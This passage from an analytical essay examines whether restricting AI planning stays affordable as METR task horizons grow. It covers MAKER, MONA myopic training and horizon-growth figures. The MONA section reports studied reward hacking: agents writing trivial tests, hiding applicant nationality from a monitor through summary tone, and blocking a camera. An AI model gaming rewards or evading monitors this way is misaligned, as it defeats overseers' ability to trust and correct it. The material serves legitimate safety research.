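Every prompt contained the full strategy for solving the puzzle. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it should make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. Repeating these two instructions solves the puzzle for any even number of disks, so the models were following a rule, much like the wall-follower in the maze, and never had to choose between plans.

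Meyerson and colleagues deliberately gave the models a rule to follow, because they wanted to test execution separately from what they call insight. They also assumed that someone had already defined what counts as a step. Their result shows that a long sequence of actions doesn't need a planner that looks far ahead once a good rule exists, but not that models could find such a rule for an unfamiliar job.

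Still, models most often suggest this same strategy when nobody gives them one. A model could have come up with the strategy itself by planning briefly at the start, so no person would have had to supply it. The million moves that followed would have needed no more planning than a hundred.

The puzzle is long only in the sense that it takes a million moves, each dependent on the last. A person making one move per second would need 12 days to finish. But a programmer could solve it in minutes by writing a program, so it might count as a short task on a measure like METR's.

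### Plans from outside the model

Meyerson and colleagues also tested letting models choose the splits themselves, on the task of multiplying large numbers. A program prompts gpt-4.1-mini for several ways to break a problem into two simpler ones and combine their answers. Further calls vote on the proposals, and the program repeats the process on each part up to a fixed depth. With enough votes, the system multiplied five-digit numbers correctly every time and six-digit numbers 95 percent of the time, better than the model did alone.

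This system searches by generating several ways to proceed and choosing among them, but it does so in text and ordinary software, where people can inspect the search. Multiplication is also easy to decompose because schoolbooks explain how to split it, and the parts never turn out to differ from what the plan assumed.

Similar designs exist for less structured work. *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving For Robust Long Horizon Tasks* (2025) describes Plan-and-Act, in which one model writes a high-level plan for using websites and another carries out the steps, revising the plan locally when necessary. *OneDayAgent* (2026) presents a scaffold that turns an everyday request into an ordered list of subtasks. Each subtask can involve calling tools and producing files, and ends by passing on a short answer. The scaffold keeps the original request available throughout, and is meant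 to prevent the model from being overloaded, drifting from the goal or losing track of what has already happened.

A conventional program can check a model's plan exactly if correctness has a formal definition. It can run through a proposed Tower of Hanoi solution, find the first illegal move and send the plan back to the model. No such program can tell whether a plan to reorganise a company will work, so someone has to predict the result or try the plan.

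### Work that doesn't split

METR's typical long task is debugging in which each fix exposes a new fault. This is much harder to divide than a set of separate ten-minute jobs or a search for a few facts in a ten-million-word text, where many people or AI calls could each take a section. Under METR's rule, neither of those counts as a long task.

Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice. A programmer blocks repeated clicks on the payment button, which prevents some of the double charges. The rest all follow a slow reply from the bank, so the programmer stops the server from resending payment requests. Now some orders go unpaid. A new agent told only to fix the unpaid orders might well turn the resending back on, and the double charges would return.

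An agent that takes over a debugging task needs more than the current state of the code. It also needs the history that might be useful, which keeps growing, and nobody knows in advance which part of it will matter. In the Towers of Hanoi, by contrast, the next agent needs only the position of the 20 disks and the previous move, and that description is as short at the millionth move as at the first.

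Decomposition could become less reliable as tasks get longer, because each handover can lose information. If each handover has a 2 percent chance (an invented figure) of leaving out something essential, a job in 40 pieces gets through all its handovers intact about 45 percent of the time, and a job in 80 pieces about 20 percent. This is another case of accumulating error, though it is less serious if later agents can rediscover what the notes left out. It still weighs against the advice to make pieces as small as possible, because smaller pieces mean more handovers. MAKER's cost formula does not account for information lost this way.

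Choosing where to split a task is also hard. *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving For Robust Long Horizon Tasks* cites an analysis in which badly chosen splits make the number of model calls and the accumulated errors grow out of control. Nobody debugging the shop could have listed the right pieces at the start, because the second and third faults were not yet visible. Something has to revise the list after each fix and decide what to try next, and it is planning if it compares several possible sequences of fixes to do so.

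The pieces then have to fit together. One agent might store prices in cents while another reads them as dollars, and each could pass its own tests. MAKER avoids this because the output of one move is the input to the next. It can also count votes by looking for identical answers, but two good repairs to the same program will rarely match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues suggest having a model judge whether two answers mean the same thing, which adds another source of error. They leave open whether there are important problems that nobody can break into small enough steps.

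So the 9 percent figure holds only for jobs with clear boundaries, short handovers and reliable checks. For debugging and similar work, a ban on far-sighted planning probably becomes a bigger disadvantage as the job gets longer, though none of these experiments measured how much bigger.

### Training for approval instead of results

Another approach keeps one agent on the whole task, with its full history, but changes how developers train it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, the most developed example of myopic training and therefore of Restriction D, the ban on optimising for distant outcomes.

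Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action at step *i* that leads to the largest total of present and later rewards:

*r*ᵢ + γ*r*ᵢ₊₁ + γ²*r*ᵢ₊₂ + …

MONA drops all the later terms and adds one new one:

*r*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ

Here *a*ᵢ is the approval, which is an overseer's judgement at step *i* of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer may think hard about the future but must judge the action before seeing what happens.

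An agent whose job is to reduce customer complaints could repair a faulty product page or quietly remove the complaints form. Ordinary training rewards the agent for removing the form, because the number of complaints later falls to zero. Under MONA, that later fall never counts towards the reward, so the agent is rewarded for removing the form only if the overseer thinks it is a good idea at the time.

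MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of steps that its designers wouldn't want. Farquhar and colleagues tested it in three settings, using the same rewards as ordinary training so that the methods differed only in whether later rewards could influence earlier actions.

In the first experiment, a small Google model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. The model earned reward for tests that were correct, even if they were too easy. With ordinary training, it learned to write the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list already in order, then submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

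In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. In the invented data, the applicant's nationality predicted the right answer every time, while income and expenses predicted it 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model got nearly every decision right by describing similar finances in a more negative tone when the applicant was English. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model reached about 70 percent, the best possible score without using nationality.

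The third was a four-by-four grid with two boxes, where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then collect the reward for both. A conventional planning program computed the best intended behaviour and supplied the approval. According to the released data, ordinary training produced an agent that blocked the camera in 91.5 percent of episodes, while the MONA agent never did and completed the task as intended 99.9 percent of the time. This is also a measured success for an outside planner, though in a world small enough for the planner to solve completely.

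### What short-sighted training costs

The MONA agents earned less reward in all three settings, but most of the reward they missed was reward for cheating. On loans, the fall from nearly 100 to 70 percent happened because the model ignored nationality, as the designers wanted. These numbers therefore don't measure how much reward MONA would lose on a task where the reward is accurate and a long-term strategy really is better.

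Farquhar and colleagues expect agents that don't plan far ahead to lose some performance. Their example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which top players at first took for a blunder. An overseer is unlikely to have approved the move, so a MONA agent would probably not have learned to play it. The agent can still do better than its overseer in some ways, because recognising a good action is often easier than thinking of it.

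With perfect approval, MONA provably produces the best possible policy. If the approval instead reflects how well an expert would do after each action, the agent provably does at least as well as that expert. Performance is therefore limited by how well the overseer can judge distant consequences, not by short-sighted training itself. That judgment is likely to get harder as tasks become longer and less familiar, which is a more specific reason than length alone to expect *k*, the horizon penalty, to grow under Restriction D.

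Better forecasts could slow that growth, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest that overseers could consult research teams or prediction markets. But traders in a prediction market might correctly predict that an action will earn a high reward without noticing that it does so by cheating. In the loan setting, the researchers tried basing approval on the decisions a fixed copy of the model would make from each summary. The model soon learned again to convey the applicant's nationality without the monitor detecting it.

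Developers can also relax the restriction by letting rewards count for a few steps ahead. In the grid world, noisy approval made a completely myopic agent less reliable. A somewhat longer horizon restored good performance without leading the agent to block the camera, but when the horizon was too long, the agent cheated again.

There is little evidence on long tasks. Both language-model tests had only two steps, and the grid world allowed at most 50. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, whose misbehaviour developers can still mostly detect and correct. In the comments on a post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, a reader asked how the method would work for an agent that uses a computer. Shah replied that an agent booking a restaurant might click some wrong links and be rather inefficient, but he didn't expect it to be useless. He took no position on how such an agent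 would compare with one trained on results.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the original contrast using the released data, then replaced the planner's approval in the grid world with that of a less reliable overseer, simple trained classifiers. The best resulting agent never blocked the camera, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and attributes the low score to too little training. The score is almost no evidence of how much MONA would eventually reduce performance. Because the agent could barely push a box, it had little chance to cheat, so the lack of cheating isn't very reassuring either.

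### Has the planning gone, or moved?

In all these designs, someone or something still looks ahead. The table shows where this happens and which restrictions each design could meet. Restriction C requires a system to meet both A and B.

| Design | Who looks ahead | A: no internal search | B: no written reasoning | D: no optimisation for distant outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAKER with the rule in the prompt | Whoever devised the rule | Plausible, but unchecked | Broken | Met |
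| One model writes a plan, others carry it out | The planning model, in text | Possible | Broken | Broken on long jobs |
| A search program plans and a model acts | The program | Possible | Possible | Broken on long jobs |
| MONA | The overseer, during training | Not addressed | Not addressed | Met by the training method |

None of the designs guarantees Restriction A. Splitting up a task gives a network less incentive to search internally, as Hubinger and colleagues hoped narrow tasks would, but doesn't prevent it. A MONA agent can search without limit within a step. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah warn that such an agent could still reason about its own long-term goals and take a step now that commits it to them later. Training would give it no incentive to do this, but wouldn't rule it out.

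A system with a written plan can serve the purpose of Restriction A without meeting Restriction D. Restriction A addresses the worry that a network may pursue a hidden objective through a search nobody can see. If one model writes out its options and chooses among them in text, and other models carry out short pieces of the plan, a person can read the plan and stop it. But the system as a whole still chooses actions for their long-term effects, so a law like the one Cohen and colleagues propose might well cover it, even though each model call handles only ten minutes of work.

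The loan experiment shows how this kind of oversight can fail. The monitor read everything the model wrote, but the model still passed nationality from one step to the next through the tone of its summaries. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information, so penalties from the monitor can't be the whole explanation. Developers who train a planner and its executors together on the final result could create the same incentive, even if every handover is in plain English. Training the planner and each executor on approval would remove that incentive, but the system would then depend on how far ahead the overseer can predict consequences.

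## How fast are AI task lengths growing, and is paid work following?

Premise 3 of the horizon argument is that the work people value and pay for is getting longer. METR's time horizons can't show this on their own, because a company could have an AI system capable of week-long projects and still use it mostly for ten-minute tasks. There is far more evidence that horizons are growing than that paid work is getting longer.

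### From seven months to under four

In March 2025, METR first estimated the doubling time at about seven months. In January 2026, it released a revised set of tasks called Time Horizon 1.1. The revision added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR then retested 14 models. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed the same, but the estimate for recent years fell.

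| Models included | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | Original or revised | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | Revised | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | Original | 109 days | 10-fold |
| Since 2024 | Revised | 89 days | 17-fold |

Changing the tasks shortened the post-2023 doubling time by a fifth, to 131 days. The confidence interval runs from 107 to 161 days, which corresponds to between 10.6-fold and 4.8-fold growth a year. The revised tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 57 and 35 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. New testing software also had some effect. On the same tasks, GPT-4o had a horizon of 9.2 minutes with METR's old software and 6.0 minutes with the new, although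 METR attributes only a small share of the overall change to the switch.

The next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026 and added tasks that would take people much longer, and some that are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold a year. That doubling time, about 110 days, falls between the revised figures for the periods since 2023 and since 2024. Horizons have kept growing at the fast recent rate, but this isn't clear evidence that growth has sped up again.

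METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI is speeding up AI development at Anthropic. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company's results on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate (interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The figure also describes benchmark scores at only one developer and can't be converted into a doubling time for task length.

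### How long are the longest tasks now?

The next table gives METR's estimates on the revised tasks, except for the last row, which comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026 that affected its measurements, so the figures in the earlier rows may have shifted a little.

| Model | Time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
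| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The interval for Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, or about sixteen months of progress at the post-2023 rate. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. The model could do nearly all the tasks in the test, so few were left that could show where its limit was. The human times for the longest tasks are also the least certain. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. METR added its warning about horizons above 16 hours in May 2026, along with its estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

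The November update included longer tasks to fix this. Faisal reports that GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person about a work week, but gives no uncertainty interval. If that means 40 hours, it is near the high end of what Cotra expected. In January 2026, she guessed that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with roughly a 20% chance that it would pass 40.

These forecasts and measurements all indicate rapid growth, despite uncertainty about individual models. The increase from 3.5 minutes to several hours is far larger than any of the uncertainty intervals. The uncertainty matters more when estimating whether today's best model has a horizon of two days or two weeks.

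### What a doubling measures

METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight-line relation with a curve that could bend, using the same curve for all 26 AI systems in the data. It predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than the straight line did, on all twelve of their accuracy measures. The curve is flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that difficulty barely rises with task length in that range. GPT-4's time horizon was inside that range in 2023, and Claude Sonnet 3.7's was past it by early 2025. The seventeenfold increase between them was therefore easier to achieve than it looks on METR's chart.

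Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But they also estimated each system's general ability at the tasks, on a scale with no units of time, and found that these scores, once rescaled, match METR's horizons almost exactly. The scores match METR's horizons more closely than the horizons from Nguyen and Fithian's own, more accurate curve do. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability at software tasks but a worse guide to how long a job a model can do.

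The relation may not stay straight for tasks lasting weeks or months. If such tasks are barely harder than day-long ones, small improvements in models will lengthen horizons sharply. If they are much harder, horizons will stall even as models improve. The second possibility bears on premise 2, because difficulty would rise sharply at great lengths if very long tasks needed an ability that shorter ones don't, such as planning. But the rise alone wouldn't show which ability they needed. Nguyen and Fithian think it will be hard to extend the test much beyond the 30 hours that the revised tasks reached.

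The doubling time is more robust than the horizons. ErnestScribbler recalculated it to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and it changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. Counting people's failed attempts as well as their successes raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. An error like that raises every model's horizon by a similar factor, so the doubling time hardly changes.

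If METR tended to give harder tasks to more skilled people, those people finished faster than a typical professional would have. The time labels on the long tasks would then be too short, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart indicates. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for this error.

Tasks of the same length also vary a lot in how hard they are for a model, which a single horizon figure doesn't show. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the model's measured horizon at the time. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern throughout the data. When an AI system attempted a task several times, its attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83 percent of cases, compared with the roughly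 60 percent expected if the odds of success depended only on how long the task takes a person. Much of a task's difficulty for a model evidently comes from something other than its length.

### Checkable work and everything else

The variation is even wider outside software. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but with very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A time horizon also means very little for work where human time doesn't predict whether a model will succeed. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found little relation between human time and AI success in video understanding, and that Mertens and colleagues (2026) found little across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

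The fast growth may be limited to work that a computer can check. Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether several measures of AI progress had accelerated. The three that had were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can verify an answer and developers can use the result as a reward in training. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without such checks.

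METR's November update included tasks of this second kind. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and in another, they scored philosophical arguments. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the tests useful and that models scored the arguments worse than people did. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the magazine that he wasn't surprised.

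A person can score a philosophical argument quickly, but models still fell short at this in the same year that they reached software tasks that take a person a work week. This fits poorly with the usual picture of AI capability moving steadily from short tasks to long ones. For the horizon argument, it means that a growing horizon in software is weak evidence of how far ahead models can usefully work in fields where nobody can check the result quickly.

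### Success on delegated work

OpenAI has published figures on the tasks its staff give to AI agents, and describes the method in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026). An AI classifier reads the record of a session, estimates how long the task would have taken a person, and assesses whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out sessions where the outcome was unclear.

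OpenAI's second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), measures how often agents finished tasks without human intervention. According to The Rundown AI's account of the report, agents did so in October on 46 percent of tasks that take a human two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent.

OpenAI cautions that its staff changed what they delegated over those months, so part of the rise may come from better choices of task. The effect could be large, because success varies widely by kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the report's extremes as 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. If people delegated only these two kinds of work, and monitoring went from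 a quarter of the tasks to half, the overall success rate would rise from about 38 to 52 percent with no improvement in the agents. Changes in delegation could also make the agents' progress look smaller than it was, if people who find that an agent handles routine jobs start giving it harder ones of the same length.

These percentages allow a rough comparison with METR's chart. If we treat the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the middles of their ranges on a logarithmic scale, and draw METR's type of curve through them, we get:

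| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length at 50 percent success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| Length at 80 percent success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

These figures are rough, because a curve through two points is unreliable and three of the four lengths lie outside the range of the data. At 50 percent success, task length grew not much more slowly than on METR's tasks, but the length itself is much shorter, about an eighteenth of the 40 hours reported for Astra. At 80 percent success, it hardly grew, because the October curve is flatter. Agents got much better at long tasks, but the curves imply that they already succeeded at most short ones and improved little there.

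### Naam's objection

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues that the well-known charts greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with estimates derived from METR's chart, all at 80 percent success. METR hasn't measured every recent model, so the estimates are METR-style horizons converted from each model's Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks.

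For the same models, the converted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's, which comes from the Gemini 4 Argon model card. The conversion gives 26.7 hours for the most capable model available on 1 September 2026. Naam says this is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons must be about 12 and 9 minutes. He adds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the charts would predict, so the gap is widening.

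Twelve minutes is close to the figures in the table above. But the slow growth seems to depend on the 80 percent standard, since the length at which agents succeed half the time more than doubled in the same table. In 2026, the length of job people can hand to an agent has changed little if they need it to be right four times out of five, but has grown a lot if they can check the work and discard the failures.

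One of the three objections Naam answers in an addendum is that the Epoch index may be the wrong basis for the comparison. This objection has some force against the largest ratios. Kwa and colleagues' work gives a ratio of about a fifth, so a 40-hour horizon for Astra implies about 8 hours at 80 percent success, far below the converted 26.7 hours. Eight hours is still 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, which agrees with Naam's ratios for matched models, and most of the gap remains.

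Another objection is that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies. Naam replies, in effect, that outsiders can't tell because Anthropic hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's, and he criticises the company for that.

The third concerns impossible tasks. METR knows that its tasks can be done, because people have done most of them. A researcher at OpenAI may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist or to make an unworkable idea work. If 15 percent of requests are impossible, an agent has to succeed on 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. To reach 50 percent overall, it has to succeed on 59 percent of them, so impossible requests distort the 80 percent standard more.

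There are other reasons to expect a gap. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear criteria that a program can check, and METR says they are much "cleaner" than most paid work. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests. METR also times people who are new to the project, and thinks an experienced employee would usually be faster. A task that takes a newcomer eight hours might take an experienced employee two. OpenAI's classifier may well estimate the experienced employee's time, in which case the two groups would assign different lengths to the same work. OpenAI also counts only unassisted successes, so if a researcher interrupts an agent because plans have changed, a task the agent would have completed may count as a failure.

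Naam is probably right that METR's chart overstates how long a job an employer can delegate and expect to get back finished. His data don't overturn the trend on well-defined tasks, and they cover only a few months at two companies.

### Are people giving AI longer jobs?

Success rates by length still don't show whether the jobs are getting longer. The most direct evidence is OpenAI's September report, which states, from internal data and staff impressions, that delegating "longer-horizon tasks" has become more common. OpenAI also says it has met its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days.

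The amount of agent work has risen sharply. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each workday of human labour, and The Rundown AI gives an average of 5.7 per researcher for October. The median researcher's daily use of agents, valued at list prices, rose from just over $600 to $2,400 in about the same period. But more running time doesn't necessarily mean longer tasks. More than two thirds of researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once, and 5.7 workdays of running time could come from four agents running for about eleven hours each or ninety agents running for half an hour each.

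Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. According to The Rundown AI, that share was 26 percent in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. The measure weights tasks by human working time, so one eight-hour task counts as much as 48 ten-minute ones. The share would rise if Claude took on longer tasks, but also if it took on many more short ones. Claude itself supplied some of the ratings used in the measure.

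People may still intervene in longer delegated jobs. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks on which agents succeeded involved at least one human intervention. The person might supply a missing password or change the approach completely. A person who changes the approach is doing some of the far-sighted planning, much as in the designs that split long tasks into pieces.

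OpenAI's breakdown of what its agents write fits this division of labour. OpenAI used a scheme from Epoch AI to sort the agents' output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating results. High-level planning made up a minimal share in August, even though every category had grown since January, and people still set the research priorities. High-level planning here covers only which projects to pursue. An agent that compares three ways of fixing a bug is also planning, but OpenAI would have counted that text as coding or technical help. The breakdown would also miss any planning in the model's activations.

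### Where the money goes

Premise 3 is about value as well as length, and the relative value of long tasks can change while the mix of task lengths stays the same. Suppose a firm spends $100,000 a month on short tasks and the same on long ones. AI then cuts the cost of the short tasks by 90 percent but can't do the long ones. Long tasks go from half of the firm's spending to 91 percent, although the firm is doing the same work as before. OpenAI expects something like this in its own research, with the tasks that are hardest to automate taking up a growing share of people's effort.

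This may be the best argument for premise 3, because it doesn't require anybody's job to change. Once short tasks are cheap, an AI developer looking for new revenue has to pursue the expensive ones that remain, and a restriction that hurts performance on those tasks costs more than it used to. The argument could fail if the firm responds to cheap short tasks by ordering so many more that its spending on them doesn't fall. It could also fail if the remaining expensive tasks are hard for reasons other than length. METR's results suggest that judgement is one such reason, and a decision that takes an experienced manager ten minutes could stay expensive long after AI systems can write software for a week.

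To settle whether paid work is following, someone would have to break down wages or revenue by the length of the tasks they pay for, and track the breakdown over several years. The success rates, running times and token bills above don't do that, and they come from unusual customers. Researchers at AI companies know the systems' weaknesses, work largely in code, and have employers who want to find out how much agents can do, so they probably hand over longer jobs, and sooner, than an insurer or a hospital would.

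## Does a fixed penalty stay tolerable as task lengths double?

A restricted model that can only handle tasks a quarter as long as its rivals can might be useless to customers, or it might match the best models from last year. Which is true depends on how fast horizons are growing and whether the horizon penalty *k* stays the same. Nobody has measured *k* for a ban on planning, so the value of 4 used below is illustrative, as are the task lengths and prices.

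### A constant penalty is a constant delay

Suppose the best unrestricted model's horizon doubles every *D* months, and a restriction always divides that horizon by *k*. The restricted model then needs log₂(*k*) more doublings to match what the unrestricted model can do today, which gives a lag of

*L* = *D* × log₂(*k*) months

A fourfold penalty equals two doublings of task length. The restricted model is therefore 7.2 months behind at the recent doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 14 months behind at the older doubling time of seven months.

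| Horizon penalty *k* | Lag in months if *D* = 3.6 | Lag in months if *D* = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 | 7 |
| 4 | 7.2 | 14 |
| 10 | 12 | 23 |
| 25 | 17 | 33 |

The length of the horizon doesn't appear in the formula, so a fourfold penalty causes the same lag in months whether the best models can do ten-minute tasks or ten-week ones, as long as *D* stays the same. Mistakes about *k* also change the lag fairly little, because doubling *k* adds only one doubling time. Faster progress shortens the lag, since the restricted model improves at the same pace as the unrestricted one, but the restricted model's horizon is still a quarter as long on any given day.

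Customers already accept reductions of this size in exchange for reliability. By Kwa and colleagues' measurements, requiring 80 percent success instead of 50 shortens the tasks a company can assign at least as much as a fourfold penalty would. But the two reductions multiply. If an unrestricted model has a 40-hour horizon at 50 percent success, a company that requires 80 percent can give it tasks of about 8 hours, and can give a restricted version tasks of only about 2 hours.

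### The same task before and after horizons grow

To see what a lag means for someone with a particular job to hand over, we need a curve that connects task length to success. Toby Ord proposed a simple one. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, treats a task as a series of steps, any of which could end the attempt, with longer tasks containing more of them. If every minute of human working time carries the same risk of failure, success decays with task length *T* the way a radioactive substance decays with time:

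success = 2^(−*T*/*h*)

The 50 percent horizon *h* is then the agent's half-life. Dividing *h* by 4 multiplies the exponent by 4, so the restricted agent's success rate is the unrestricted agent's raised to the fourth power. This equals the unrestricted agent's chance of succeeding at the task four times in a row.

If an unrestricted agent has a horizon of 8 hours, it succeeds on a 15-minute task 98 percent of the time, and the restricted agent succeeds 92 percent of the time. On an 8-hour task, their success rates are 50 percent and 6 percent. After four doublings, which take about 14 months at the recent rate, the unrestricted horizon is 128 hours, and the success rates on the same 8-hour task are 96 percent and 84 percent.

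At any one date, a fixed penalty hurts more on longer tasks, but on a task of fixed length it hurts less as horizons grow. A customer whose tasks lengthen as fast as horizons do sees no change, because success depends only on *T* divided by *h*. On a 128-hour task, the agents in the example are back to success rates of 50 and 6 percent. The restriction becomes a bigger handicap over time only for customers whose tasks lengthen faster than horizons. At the recent rate, those tasks would have to lengthen more than tenfold a year. It seems unlikely that paid work as a whole is changing that fast, though no one has measured it.

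### Does this depend on the half-life model?

The half-life model implies that the 80 percent horizon is about a third of the 50 percent horizon. Kwa and colleagues' measured ratio is a quarter to a sixth, so real success rates fall off more gradually than the model predicts. Ord gave up the constant failure rate in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits the change to an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve called the Weibull distribution. In terms of the horizon, it is

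success = 2^(−(*T*/*h*)^*c*)

When *c* is 1, this is the half-life model. Hamilton's estimates for AI agents cluster around 0.6, and his estimate for people is about 0.37. A lower *c* means worse results on tasks shorter than the horizon and better results on longer ones.

METR's own curve can also be written in terms of *T*/*h*, as 1 / (1 + (*T*/*h*)^*β*). The next table shows all three curves under a fourfold penalty, with *c* at 0.6 and *β* at 0.86 as before. Each cell gives the unrestricted agent's success rate, then the restricted agent's.

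| Task length | Unrestricted horizon | Half-life (%) | Weibull (%) | METR's curve (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 8 hours | 98 / 92 | 92 / 82 | 95 / 86 |
| 8 hours | 8 hours | 50 / 6 | 50 / 20 | 50 / 23 |
| 80 hours | 8 hours | 0.1 / near 0 | 6 / 0.2 | 12 / 4 |
| 8 hours | 128 hours | 96 / 84 | 88 / 74 | 92 / 77 |

The main conclusion holds for every curve: the restricted agent loses proportionally more on longer tasks, and its disadvantage on the 8-hour task shrinks as horizons grow. But the size of the loss on long tasks depends heavily on the curve. On METR's, a fourfold penalty divides the odds of success by 4^0.86, or about 3.3, at every task length, so the restricted agent always succeeds at least about 30 percent as often as the unrestricted one. Under the half-life model, this ratio falls toward zero as tasks get longer. On the 80-hour task, the unrestricted agent succeeds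 once in a thousand attempts and the restricted agent about once in a trillion.

The curves also differ for very short tasks. Ord notes that the 99 percent horizon is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's, and that METR's curve fits only slightly better. The data are therefore not enough to determine how long a task either agent could complete with near-perfect reliability.

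Ord read Hamilton's result as evidence that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the curve can't establish this. Suppose each task has its own constant failure rate, and some tasks are much harder than others of the same length. The average success rate then falls slowly as tasks get longer, because most successes on long tasks come from the easy ones. When *β* is 1 or less, some mixture of constant failure rates would produce exactly METR's curve.

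This means the half-life model could be right about each task while METR's curve is right about the average. If a restriction has the same effect as making every task four times as long, average success on 8-hour tasks falls from 50 to 23 percent. Among those tasks, the agent's success rate falls from 95 to 81 percent on an easy one and from 50 to 6 percent on a borderline one. How much a customer loses therefore depends on the mix of easy and borderline tasks as well as on their length.

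The loss on individual tasks could be even steeper. Zhao used METR's repeated runs to test whether an agent's risk of failure grows more than proportionally with task length. In the main analysis of the newer data, the results for nine of ten frontier models suggested that it does. If the typical frontier estimate from that analysis is right, the task with a 95 percent success rate would fall to about 47 percent under the same restriction, rather than 81 percent. But when Zhao kept only tasks that people had been timed doing, the results didn't clearly show this pattern for any of the models.

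### When the restricted model improves more slowly

So far *k* has stayed constant, but a restriction that slows the growth of horizons makes the gap widen over time. Suppose a restricted model starts level with its rivals, but its horizon doubles every 12 months while theirs double every 3.6 months. Their horizons grow about tenfold a year, so the ratio of their horizons to its own grows about fivefold a year.

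| Years after the restriction starts | Horizon penalty *k* | Months until the restricted model matches today's unrestricted one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 28 |
| 2 | 25 | 56 |
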